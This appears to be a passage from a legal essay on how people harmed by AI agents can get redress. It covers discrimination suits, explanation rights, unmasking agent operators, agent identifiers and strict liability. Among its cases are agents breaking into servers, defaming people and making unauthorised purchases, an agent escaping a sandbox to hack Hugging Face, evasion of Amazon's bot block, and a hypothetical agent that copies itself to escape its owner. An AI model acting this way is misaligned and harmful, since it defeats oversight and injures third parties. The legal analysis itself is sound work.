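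The last point is weaker than it looks because most job applications end in rejection or silence. The useful comparison is how often older applicants advanced with the features on and with them off. But Workday is right that each member must show some contact with the AI. Sellers reports that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications using Workday's tools, and nobody has established how many of those involved the disputed features. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the group, each applicant will have to decide whether to bring a federal lawsuit over one lost job.

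### The SafeRent settlement

Tenants have already obtained money from SafeRent, a vendor that sells landlords a score predicting whether an applicant will be a good tenant. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, had a housing voucher, a public subsidy paid directly to the landlord. According to Cohen Milstein, one of the law firms that represented the tenants, vouchers cover more than 73 per cent of the rent on average, but the score ignored them. An applicant could therefore get a low score even though the government would pay most of the rent.

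According to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*, SafeRent argued that it only produced a report and that landlords made the decisions. The judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground. The federal Fair Housing Act suits such claims better than employment law. It forbids making housing unavailable because of race and does not limit that ban to landlords, so the tenants did not have to prove that SafeRent was anyone's agent.

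The parties settled for $2.275 million, and the court gave final approval on 20 November 2024. The money was for Massachusetts applicants with vouchers whom landlords had turned down because of their scores. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) reports the main restrictions, under which SafeRent may not give landlords a score or an accept-or-decline recommendation for voucher holders for five years, and a landlord who wants a score must certify that the applicant has no voucher. These restrictions may help future tenants more than the money helped past ones, but other vendors can still argue that landlords make the decisions.

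### What Washington has stopped doing

The Justice Department supported the SafeRent tenants in court, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, filed a brief supporting Mobley. Neither agency is likely to support similar claims now. On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered both to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC also deleted its guidance on hiring algorithms, and in September 2025 it told staff to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact.

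The order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment discrimination law in 1991, and Elena can still sue under that law or the age statute. She has lost the chance of a free investigation by the EEOC, which can demand an employer's records. But that loss is easy to overstate, because the EEOC had never brought its own case over an employer's use of AI, as Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) points out.

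### Learning the reason in America

Elena can use these laws only if she suspects that something went wrong. American borrowers have the best chance of finding out. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must normally reply within 30 days and either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low doesn't count as a specific reason.

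The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers jobs and homes as well as loans. A business that rejects someone because of an outside company's report must name that company, and the applicant can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. Employers must send the applicant the report before rejecting them. The Act was meant for companies that compile files on people, so it may not cover an agent that reads only the résumé an applicant uploaded. A pending California suit against Eightfold AI may help settle how far the Act extends. HR Dive reports that Eightfold allegedly gathered information on applicants from unverified outside sources and ranked the applicants by "likelihood of success".

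Colorado will go further. Its 2024 AI Act would have required businesses to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI, but the legislature replaced it before it took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, homes, loans, insurance, education, health care and public benefits. If Elena applied in Colorado, the hospital would have to give notice that it used such a tool. Within 30 days of rejecting her, it would have to explain the tool's role, name Larkfield and tell her how to find out more, though by then it may well have hired someone else. She could correct false data and ask for a review by a trained person with authority to change the decision, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

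Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these duties, and a company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation first. Elena could still sue under the state's existing discrimination law. Under the new act, developers as well as deployers can be liable in such a suit, each according to its share of the fault. The act also voids contracts that make one of them pay for the other's discrimination.

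The act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) says this depends on the attorney general finishing the necessary rules in time, but the act's start-date clause contains no such condition. A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could still delay the start date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

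In California, regulations in force since October 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated hiring systems, and applicants can sue under that law. From January 2027, separate privacy regulations will require larger businesses to give notice before a machine replaces or largely replaces human judgment in an important decision. These businesses must also explain the decision on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out or appeal to a human. Individuals cannot sue for breaches of the privacy regulations, and a business may avoid these rules by having a person make a genuine decision with the software's help.

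### Learning the reason in Europe

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made by a machine alone that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A business may use such decisions if a contract requires it, if a law permits it or if the person explicitly agrees. When the business relies on a contract or on the person's agreement, the person can insist on human involvement, give their side and contest the result.

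The EU's Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* (2023) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. This closed off much of a vendor's argument that it only calculated the score and the bank made the decision. A German bank had refused someone a loan after getting a score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, which would not reveal how it weighted the data. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the court reasoned, the applicant would have no useful rights against SCHUFA, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. Judge Lin worried about the same gap in *Mobley* seven months later.

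In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she had a right to an explanation she could understand of how the system had used her data to reach its result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the credit agency claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much she can see.

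Article 86 of the EU AI Act extends the right to an explanation to some decisions that a human makes with a machine's help. It covers systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, including those for recruitment and credit scoring, and the person must believe that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 the EU institutions agreed to delay parts of the Act, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) mentions. Under the delay, the rules that classify recruitment and credit systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, so applicants probably cannot rely on Article 86 before then.

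The United Kingdom loosened its rules with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits most fully automated decisions unless they use sensitive data such as health records. People can still ask for information, contest the result and have a human review it.

### Refused by mistake

Suppose the agent rejected Elena because it misread the expiry date on her accounting certificate, a mistake unrelated to her age. In Colorado she could learn about the mistake and have the date corrected, but she would get no money under the new act. A negligence claim against Larkfield would face the rule against recovering pure economic loss.

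English law doesn't offer much more help. In *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), the House of Lords let a man sue his former employer for a careless reference that had cost him work. But the employer knew him and had chosen to write about him. In *Smeaton v Equifax* (2013), a credit agency's file wrongly showed a man as bankrupt, and he blamed it for his failure to get a business loan. The Court of Appeal held that the agency owed him no duty of care in negligence, and his data-protection claim also failed. Larkfield's position is closer to Equifax's than to a former employer's.

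Some victims of mistakes receive compensation. When Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California in 2011, the dealer refused to sell to him because a report from the credit agency TransUnion wrongly linked his name to a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. He sued for himself and thousands of others under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the 1,853 people whose false reports had gone to businesses could claim damages, but not the people whose reports had stayed in TransUnion's files. The GDPR also allows compensation if a company breaks its rules, for instance by using inaccurate data. An applicant who wants lost wages, however, must show that she would have got the job without the mistake.

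These laws deal with false facts better than with poor judgment. If the agent read Elena's certificate correctly but underrated her, there may be nothing to correct. Colorado's act expressly does not require anyone to correct opinions, predictions or scores. An agent's misjudgment can harm her more than a manager's, which affects one job, because the agent may underrate her at every hospital that rents it. Employers can still fairly say that managers have always misjudged people and that no court could rerun every hiring decision.

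### People whom agents crowd out

Other people lose out to agents that never assessed them. Omar needs physiotherapy for his broken leg and checks a clinic's website every lunchtime for cancelled appointments. Other patients' agents check every second, so he never finds a free appointment. He has no contract with those patients, and no agent has lied to him, broken into anything or treated him worse because of who he is.

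English judges have long refused to compensate people merely for losing to a competitor. In 1410 two schoolmasters in Gloucester sued a newcomer whose rival school had forced them to cut their fees, and they lost. *Keeble v Hickeringill* (1707) suggests a limit. Keeble had a pond for catching wild ducks, and his neighbour fired guns to frighten them away. Chief Justice Holt held the neighbour liable, but said that he could lawfully have drawn the ducks to a pond of his own. An agent that books one appointment quickly is like a neighbour who sets up his own pond, but one that reserves fifty so that nobody else can book them, then releases forty-nine, is closer to the neighbour who fired the guns. No court seems to have applied the case this way, and Keeble, unlike Omar, was protecting his livelihood.

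Legislators have paid more attention to access to concerts than to access to clinics. The American BOTS Act of 2016 forbids people to get around ticket limits and other sales controls for events at larger venues, but only the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can enforce it. In 2018 Britain made it a crime to use software to exceed ticket limits for financial gain, but the offence would not cover a fan whose agent buys seats for his own family. EU law forbids traders to resell event tickets that they bought by using software to evade such limits, and requires member states to give consumers harmed by the practice a remedy. A fan who paid a tout double has a measurable loss, but one who got no ticket would have to show that, without the software, she would have been near enough to the front of the queue to get one.

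Courts can award damages for a lost chance. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), one of fifty finalists in a beauty contest missed her interview because the organiser had not given her proper notice. The Court of Appeal upheld her award of £100 for losing the chance to be one of the twelve finalists who would win acting jobs. But she had a contract with the organiser, while Omar has none with the clinic or with the patients whose agents booked the appointments before he could.

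## How can a victim find out whose agent it was?

Omar has no claim against the patients whose agents booked the appointments before he could, so it hardly matters that he can't name them. Ruth does have a claim, but she needs to know whom to sue, and neither the web page accusing her of fraud nor the emails to her clients mention Daniel. For now, she would have to rely on the methods courts have long used to identify anonymous wrongdoers.

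### Suing a defendant with no name

If Ruth lives in the United States, she can sue "John Doe" and ask a judge to let her collect evidence before she has served anyone with the lawsuit, which the rules normally forbid. If the judge agrees, she sends a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, to the company that hosts the web page. The host usually warns its customer, who can object through a lawyer without giving his name. If he doesn't object, or loses, the host hands over the account's email address, its payment details, and the IP addresses (numbers that identify internet connections) used to log in.

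An IP address identifies an internet provider, so Ruth sends the provider a second subpoena for the name of the subscriber who had that address at that minute. She then replaces "John Doe" with the subscriber's name and serves the complaint on him.

Agents can add steps to the search. If Daniel's agent runs on a machine that Larkfield rents from a cloud company, the host's records show the cloud company's address, not Daniel's. The cloud company can name Larkfield, but Larkfield must work out which customer's agent opened the account at 2.14 in the morning. If thousands of agents share that address and Larkfield kept no record of their outgoing traffic, Larkfield may not be able to tell.

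Each subpoena takes weeks, or months if somebody objects. The court's fee is a few hundred dollars, but a lawyer typically charges several thousand for an unopposed search and tens of thousands for a contested one. The deadline for suing may also pass before Ruth learns the name. Federal courts often refuse to let a claimant add the real name after the deadline, because they don't treat not knowing a name as the kind of mistake the rules let a claimant correct. California lets a claimant add the name later if she sued a "Doe" defendant in time.

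Texas, Illinois and New York let people ask a court for help identifying the deployer before they sue. A copyright owner can, without suing, get a subpoena from a court clerk to identify an infringer. Ruth would have this option if the agent had also copied a photograph she had taken.

The Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, lets hosts and email companies give private litigants a customer's account records but generally not the contents of his messages. Ruth could learn Daniel's name with a subpoena, but she would probably have to sue him before she could see what he had told the agent to do.

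### When judges protect the speaker

The First Amendment protects anonymous speech, so American judges require more than a lawsuit before they unmask a critic. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a software company wanted the names of people who had criticised it on a Yahoo message board. A New Jersey appeals court held that anyone seeking a speaker's name this way must try to notify the speaker, identify the exact statements and produce evidence for each element of the claim. The judge must then weigh the strength of the case against the speaker's right to anonymity. The company didn't get one critic's name because it couldn't show that his posts had harmed it.

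Delaware's Supreme Court adopted a simpler test in *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), after an anonymous blogger had mocked a town councillor's mental state. The claimant must try to notify the speaker and must produce enough evidence to survive summary judgment, but the court does not separately weigh the two sides' interests. The councillor lost because reasonable readers would have taken the posts as opinion.

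Ruth should pass either test. Her professional body can confirm that it never expelled her, and her clients can say why they left. Someone whom an agent had merely called a gatekeeper, as MJ Rathbun called Shambaugh, might never learn the operator's name. *Cahill* makes one allowance that suits cases about agents. The claimant need not yet prove what was in the speaker's mind, which she can hardly do before she knows who he is.

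It is less clear whether an operator deserves this protection for words he neither wrote nor read, and no court seems to have decided the point. Daniel would be claiming a right to anonymous speech while denying that the speech was his. But many people use agents to draft their own political opinions, and a judge can't tell at this stage whether the account's operator is one of them.

Priya, whose booking server the agent broke into, would have an easier time getting the name. Breaking into a server isn't expression, so judges normally ask only whether she has a plausible claim and really needs the name.

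### Norwich Pharmacal orders

English courts can order someone who gets mixed up in another person's wrongdoing, even innocently, to tell the victim what they know. This is called a Norwich Pharmacal order, after *Norwich Pharmacal v Customs and Excise* (1973). Somebody was importing a chemical in breach of Norwich Pharmacal's patent, and the customs authorities knew who but would not tell the company. The House of Lords ordered them to disclose the importer's identity.

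Ruth would have to show that somebody had arguably wronged her, that the web host was involved in the wrong and probably had the information, and that she needed it to seek redress. The judge would also consider whether the order was proportionate. In *Rugby Football Union v Viagogo* (2012), the Supreme Court upheld an order to name people who had resold rugby tickets at inflated prices, despite their right to data protection.

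The host is not accused of anything, so the applicant normally pays the host's costs and tries to recover them later from the wrongdoer. Ruth therefore has to pay before she knows whether Daniel has any money. An unopposed application can cost several thousand pounds. The process is harder if the host is abroad. Since October 2022 the court rules have expressly allowed claimants to serve these applications on foreign companies, but an American host may ignore an English order. Ruth could instead ask an American federal court for evidence to use in an English case, under a statute that foreign claimants often use to identify people behind online accounts.

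### Where the trail ends

The search often ends at a service that hides its customers' addresses, a server paid for in cryptocurrency, or a provider that has already deleted its records. Ruth should therefore write to every company involved in the first few days and ask it to preserve its records. A letter from a stranger doesn't always oblige a company to do so, but many will keep them until a subpoena arrives.

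The person named on an internet account may not be the one who ran the agent. In *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018), a film company traced an illegal download to the internet connection of an adult care home and sued the man who paid the bill. A federal appeals court held that paying for the connection was not enough to make a plausible case against him, since residents and visitors could use it too. If Daniel shared his connection with three flatmates, Ruth would need more evidence to show which of them ran the agent.

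Hugging Face had engineers who could search its logs for the name of an OpenAI server. A surveyor or a two-person booking company has to pay someone to do this, and may spend more finding the operator than the claim is worth.

### What published designs offer strangers

A developer could spare victims much of this work by giving them a way to report what an agent did. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined whether published descriptions of agents include a way to do this. They collected 63 documents, 46 of them research papers and the rest sources such as technical manuals, engineering notes and governance frameworks. For each document, one of the two researchers recorded whether particular functions were clearly present, partly present, unclear or absent.

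The documents described what agents do much better than what happens after a mistake. Forty clearly described the tools an agent could use, and 37 clearly described records of its actions. Only two clearly described a way to undo or repair an action's effects, and only one clearly described a way for someone to challenge an action and have it reviewed. That one was a general paper on designing AI that people can contest, not a description of a working agent.

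Shi and DiFranzo found that thirty documents clearly acknowledged that agents affect third parties, but rarely gave those people notice, standing to complain, an identifier for the action or a way to challenge it. In their example, a booking agent cancels another passenger's travel. The airline may have a perfect log, but the passenger has no reference number to use when asking about the cancellation.

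The study is limited because it had no second coder to check the judgments, its sample was not representative, and a research paper about tool use wouldn't necessarily describe a complaints department. Shi and DiFranzo accept that companies may have controls they don't publish, so we shouldn't conclude that 62 of 63 agents lack a complaints route. Unpublished controls can still be useful to a company's engineers, but a complaints route doesn't help a bystander like Ruth unless she can find it.

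They propose an action identifier, a reference number for a single act. A person affected would see only the act that concerned them, the authority the operator claimed for it, the responsible organisation and how to get the act corrected. Priya would have learned that somebody's agent deleted a customer's booking at a given time, and whom to ask about it. But she couldn't have got the number unless the agent's makers had built a way to deliver it to her. Agent identifiers could help when they haven't.

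### How an agent identifier works

An agent identifier is a verifiable label that links an agent or its actions to a responsible person or firm. Suppose Larkfield issues one when Daniel sets up his agent. Larkfield first checks who he is, perhaps through his bank card or passport, and records that the identifier belongs to his account. An independent registry could do this instead, as licensing authorities do for cars.

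Larkfield ties the label to a pair of cryptographic keys so that nobody can pass off a copied label as their own. The agent's software signs messages with the private key, which it keeps secret. Larkfield publishes the matching public key, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to forge one.

When the agent visits Priya's booking site, it signs its request. Her server looks up the public key, confirms that the signature matches and saves the identifier in its log. The signature normally includes the time and the site's address, so a thief who records the message can't replay it later or on another site.

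Priya doesn't learn Daniel's name at this stage. After the break-in she takes the identifier to Larkfield, which knows it is Daniel's and discloses his name if a court orders it to. She needs one order against a company she can identify, rather than a series of subpoenas that may never identify him.

If Daniel loses his key or his agent starts breaking into servers, Larkfield revokes the identifier by marking it invalid on a list that websites check. It could also issue identifiers that expire after an hour and stop renewing Daniel's. Revocation prevents new harm but doesn't help existing victims, so even after an identifier becomes invalid, Larkfield must keep its record of who held it.

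### Four versions

In 2024, Chan and colleagues made an early proposal to give each running instance of an AI system, such as one user's session, its own identifier, so that two people using the same model would have different ones. An identifier could also link to information about the system, including its safety tests and past incidents. They described what the scheme should achieve but left most of the engineering open.

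In 2025 South and colleagues proposed authenticated delegation, which builds on the technology that lets people log in to one website with an account from another. It uses one digital credential for the user, a second for the agent, and a third in which the user authorises the agent to do certain things for a set time. Shi and DiFranzo describe the resulting authority as scoped, auditable and revocable. Daniel's credential might permit the agent to book exercise classes for up to £20. That wouldn't stop the agent from exploiting a flaw in Priya's server, but it would show that Daniel had only authorised it to make a booking.

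Signed web requests are simpler and already in use. The internet's main standards body published a general method for signing web traffic in 2024, and companies including Cloudflare have been adapting it for bots and agents. OpenAI began signing the requests of its ChatGPT agent in 2025. A website can use the signature to identify which company's service sent the request, but not which customer was using it, so Priya would still depend on that company's records.

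The Agent Name Service became a project of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software, on 10 November 2026. According to the foundation, the standard builds on the domain name system, which matches website names to addresses, and on the certificates websites already use to prove their identity. It covers how agents get names, how operators publish them, how others verify them and how to detect unauthorised changes, and it includes a public log. Eleven organisations support it, though the specifications were still labelled early drafts in mid-November.

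The public log could help a victim because it should preserve evidence of who registered a name even if the operator later deletes everything. However, it does not record what the agent did afterwards. The scheme also works better for a company whose agent deals with customers from a fixed address than for Daniel, who may not own a domain.

A domain is also only partial proof of identity. An ordinary website certificate shows only that someone controls the domain, and many registrars keep owners' details private. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, companies that register domains must verify owners' details and answer justified requests for them within 72 hours. Where such rules don't apply, Priya may need another subpoena.

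These schemes help Ruth only if the web host and the email company take part. Priya owns a server that can check a signature, but the agent never visited anything Ruth owns. The host would have to record the agent's identifier when it published the page, and let a person named on the page use that identifier.

### Three duties that are easy to confuse

Identifiers are voluntary in most places, and laws that appear to require them often impose a different duty. A company might have to disclose that its agent is an AI, keep a log of what the agent does, or name whoever operates it, and only the last of these directly identifies whom a victim could sue.

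The EU has mostly legislated for the first. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required developers to design systems that interact directly with people so that they know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The article protects anyone who talks to the system, not only its customers, so it should cover Joan when a machine telephones her in her son's voice. Criminals will ignore the rule, and an agent can comply with it by telling her that it is an AI, without saying who sent it. California's 2018 law on bots is narrower. It forbids people to use a bot to deceive Californians about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

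Only some operators have a legal duty to identify themselves. EU law requires online businesses to publish their names and addresses, but Daniel isn't a business. American telephone rules require anyone who makes a call with an artificial voice to state at the start who is responsible for it, and the Federal Communications Commission confirmed in 2024 that this includes voices made by AI. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States appear to have no general rule of this kind for agents that browse, publish or send messages.

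Computer scientists have paid little attention to the question either. According to Riedl and Desai, the field's standard model of an agent includes only the program and its programmer or user. The law of agency also considers the third party, who needs to know whether the agent has a principal and whether that principal is worth dealing with. Human agents have a practical reason to disclose this, because under American law an agent who makes a contract without naming the principal is usually personally liable on it. Software can't be liable for anything, so disclosure has to be encouraged or required in some other way.

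Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the AI Act require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, and require both developers and professional operators to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. After this year's delay, these rules will apply to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from 2 December 2027. A general assistant like Daniel's will usually fall outside them. Even where the rules apply, Ruth might have a year or more to sue, but the logs could be deleted after six months, before she had identified anyone to ask for them.

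In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on how organisations could identify their agents, control what they may do and log their actions. The paper focuses on agents used inside businesses. It creates no legal duties, though courts may one day treat NIST's advice as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

China combines all three duties to some extent. Labelling rules in force since September 2025 require AI services to mark generated content visibly and to embed the provider's name or code and a content number in the file. A service that provides unlabelled content at a user's request must keep a record of who received it for at least six months. Chinese law also requires people to register for many online services under their real identities. If Ruth found a labelled file, she could go straight to the company that generated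 it, which would know who its customer was, but a government critic could be traced in the same way.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In the leading American dispute over whether an agent must identify itself, the victim is Amazon, which has far more power than Ruth or Priya. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with a built-in agent that can shop for its user. In October 2025 Amazon's lawyer demanded that Perplexity identify the agent whenever it visited Amazon's store. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025) accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser, and said that after Amazon blocked the agent in August, Perplexity released a new version within 24 hours to get around the block.

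Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. Its complaint compared Perplexity to a trespasser who used code instead of a lockpick, and Perplexity called Amazon's threats "bullying" (Insurance Journal, 2025). On 9 March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily barred Perplexity from using agents in Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data the agents had collected (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026).

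The argument centred on the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends to each website to describe itself. The string is weak identification because the browser's maker can write anything in it. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains that browsers have imitated one another for years because many websites disable features for browsers they don't recognise. Chrome's string, for example, contains the names of Mozilla and Safari. This practice makes Perplexity's conduct look more ordinary, but it doesn't explain the alleged overnight change to avoid a block. The parties dispute whether Perplexity altered the string deliberately.

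On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the injunction in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*. Smith (2026) wrote for three judges that Perplexity had probably not "accessed" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the customer's machine. The agent sends Perplexity screenshots and receives instructions, but only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon. The customer therefore accessed the store, using the agent as a tool. The judges worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary shoppers criminals.

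The judges did not rule that agents may hide what they are. Smith left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the agent's actions in other contexts, including tort, and whether different facts about Perplexity's control over the agent would change the result. Amazon can still regulate visitors through its terms of service. It asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

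The ruling could hurt Priya's hacking claim against Larkfield. If Daniel's agent ran in his own browser, Larkfield could argue that Daniel, who didn't know about the break-in, was the one who accessed her server. She would have a better answer to that argument if the agent ran on Larkfield's machines and contacted her server directly, as many agents do.

On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that data from its own servers contradicted. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon had also blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, which Amazon says does not identify itself. Both moves rely on contract law, which suits Amazon because its customers have accepted conditions that require agents to identify themselves, but a bystander has no such conditions to enforce.

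Amazon was also asking for less than most bystanders need. Its customers log in, so it already knew whose agent was shopping and wanted to know only that the shopper was an agent. Even if Perplexity had fully complied, the disclosure would not have helped a stranger harmed by Comet find the user.

### When identification becomes a reason to exclude

Amazon gives respectable reasons for its demand. Kaba argued that a store can't protect its customers from insecure agents if it can't recognise agents, and pointed to published reports that Comet was vulnerable to hijacking and phishing. But Amazon also sells its own agents. Perplexity says the lawsuit is meant to suppress a competitor that threatens Amazon's advertising, and Educated Guesswork makes a similar point. An agent can ignore the products that sellers have paid Amazon to display and choose what the customer would prefer. The Knight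 First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

Both sides have a point, and the conflict matters to victims because developers won't adopt identifiers that get their products banned. One solution is for an independent issuer to certify that a person is responsible for an agent without telling the website which company made it. Amazon could then refuse uncertified agents and report a certified one that misbehaved, but it couldn't single out Perplexity's. Amazon would probably object that some companies' agents are less secure than others.

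### Agents that would escape

The hardest agents to identify are those whose operators don't want to be found. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on a computer at home without an identifier from any company. Websites could refuse agents without identifiers, but an agent that controls an ordinary browser can pass for a person. The victim then has to rely on tracing IP addresses.

Despite this weakness, an identifier would work for many of the harms to bystanders, which come from people like Daniel, who used a commercial product and had no wish to hide. Number plates likewise help the victims of careless drivers, even though bank robbers use stolen cars.

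Stolen keys can implicate the wrong person. If a thief copies Miriam's key and uses it to break into Priya's server, the log points to Miriam, because the signature proves only which key was used. Courts should therefore treat an identifier as they treated the care home's internet connection, as a reason to investigate its holder and not as proof against her. Short expiry times and storing keys in hardware that won't release them both help. Neither helps when someone hijacks the agent with hidden instructions, because the agent then signs the attacker's requests with a valid key.

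An agent might also keep running after it has lost any connection to an owner. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, imagines an agent called Lucy that moves money into a wallet only it controls, rents a server and copies itself there. Lopez, who founded an organisation that works on accountability for AI, accepts that nobody has documented such an agent but sees no technical obstacle to one. Lucy would still need to run on a computer that somebody owns. A cloud company that checked its customers' identities might refuse to rent to it, and one that received a complaint could switch it off. Whoever first started Lucy would also have left traces, though these might be too old to follow.

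### Privacy and anonymous speech

If Daniel's agent used the same identifier everywhere, websites could combine their records to profile his health, politics and shopping. Engineers can prevent this by giving the agent a different identifier for each site, which only the issuer can connect to him, but the issuer then holds a very sensitive list. Logs also pose a privacy risk, because a record detailed enough to prove what an agent did to Priya may also contain Daniel's private messages. Shi and DiFranzo recommend keeping only what a dispute would require and limiting what each person can see.

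South Korea tried something similar with people. From 2007 it required large websites to verify the identity of anyone who posted a comment, so that victims of abuse could find out who wrote it. In 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of two popular sites. The Constitutional Court struck down the law in 2012, finding that it restricted speech without evidence that it had meaningfully reduced illegal posts.

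American courts would probably strike down a law that required every agent to display its operator's name. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court held that Ohio could not punish a woman for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. A person who asks an agent to write such a leaflet has the same reasons to stay anonymous as someone who writes it herself.

A sealed identifier is easier to defend. The public would see only a number, and the issuer would reveal the name only if a judge ordered it under a test like the one in *Dendrite* or *Cahill*. Ruth could then find Daniel with a single court application, while someone who merely disliked his views on cycle lanes could not. This works only if the issuer is honest, keeps its records safe and is within reach of a court. An operator who expected trouble would look for an issuer that met none of these conditions.

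## Should developers and operators be liable without fault?

Suppose Grace has identified everyone responsible for the agent that started the fire, and the logs show that Daniel and Larkfield both took reasonable care. She would lose a negligence claim, but under strict liability she would only have to prove that the agent caused her burns. Courts already apply strict liability to a few dangerous things besides defective products, and American legislators have proposed extending it to some AI systems.

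### Elephants, reservoirs and explosives

Anyone who keeps a wild animal is liable for the harm it does, however carefully they guard it. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog barked at a circus elephant, which chased it, knocked over a booth and injured a performer. The judge accepted that this elephant was no more dangerous than a cow, but the circus still had to pay because the law classifies animals by species.

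The keeper of a tame animal is usually liable without fault only if he knew it could be dangerous. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), three frightened horses broke out of their field and one collided with a car. The House of Lords held the owners liable despite adequate fencing, because they knew that horses bolt when they panic. Similarly, an agent usually behaves well but may improvise when something blocks its way, and Larkfield knows this. However, the English rule comes from a statute about animals, and no court seems to have extended it to software.

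*Rylands v Fletcher* made a landowner liable for keeping something likely to do damage if it escaped. The Hugging Face incident fits that description well, since OpenAI kept something dangerous in an enclosure and it got out. But in *Transco v Stockport* (2003), the House of Lords confined the rule to extraordinary uses of land and to property damage, so Grace could not claim for her burns. Her claim for the damage to her flat would probably fail too. In *Gore v Stannard* (2012), a fire at a tyre dealer's premises spread to the business next door, and the Court of Appeal refused to apply *Rylands* because only the fire had escaped, not the tyres.

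American courts developed *Rylands* into a broader rule about abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, judges consider how likely and how serious the harm could be, whether reasonable care can remove the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits its location, and whether its value to the community outweighs its dangers. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, they consider only whether a highly significant risk of physical harm remains when everyone takes reasonable care, and whether the activity is uncommon.

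Courts often decide whether to impose strict liability by asking whether reasonable care could have prevented the harm. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago and cost almost $1 million to clean up. Judge Posner refused to apply strict liability. He reasoned that careful maintenance could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was enough. But in *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972), a teenager died in an explosion when she drove into petrol that had spilled from a runaway trailer. Washington's Supreme Court imposed strict liability, partly because such explosions tend to destroy the evidence of what went wrong. Grace could make a similar argument about an agent whose behaviour nobody can reproduce.

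### Does running an agent qualify?

Daniel's use of an agent would probably fail the American test because millions of people use AI assistants and most assistants do no physical harm. His case is weaker on whether reasonable care could prevent the harm. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes an OpenAI agent that spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission, despite safeguards designed to stop such purchases. Haykel concludes that agents may do harm even without gross carelessness, but one unauthorized grocery order does not prove that reasonable care could not have prevented it.

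The result may change if the activity is building powerful models rather than using them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, defines the activity this way and points out that only a few companies build such models. But an activity can be common even if few companies engage in it. The *Restatement (Third)* gives the example of electricity, which one company may supply to a whole town through wires that everyone lives with. AI models may already be common in the same way.

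The law professor Ryan Calo says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they consider AI socially useful.

Testing hacking agents with their safeguards off is a better candidate for strict liability, since few companies do it and the danger is obvious. OpenAI could still cite *Indiana Harbor* and argue that a better sandbox would have contained the agents. But that argument implies that care could have prevented the attack, which is awkward for a company also facing negligence claims. Another obstacle for Hugging Face is that this kind of strict liability covers physical harm, and most of its losses were financial.

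### Care and activity

The economist Steven Shavell set out the main economic argument for strict liability in 1980. It concerns whether people should carry on a risky activity at all, as well as how carefully they do it.

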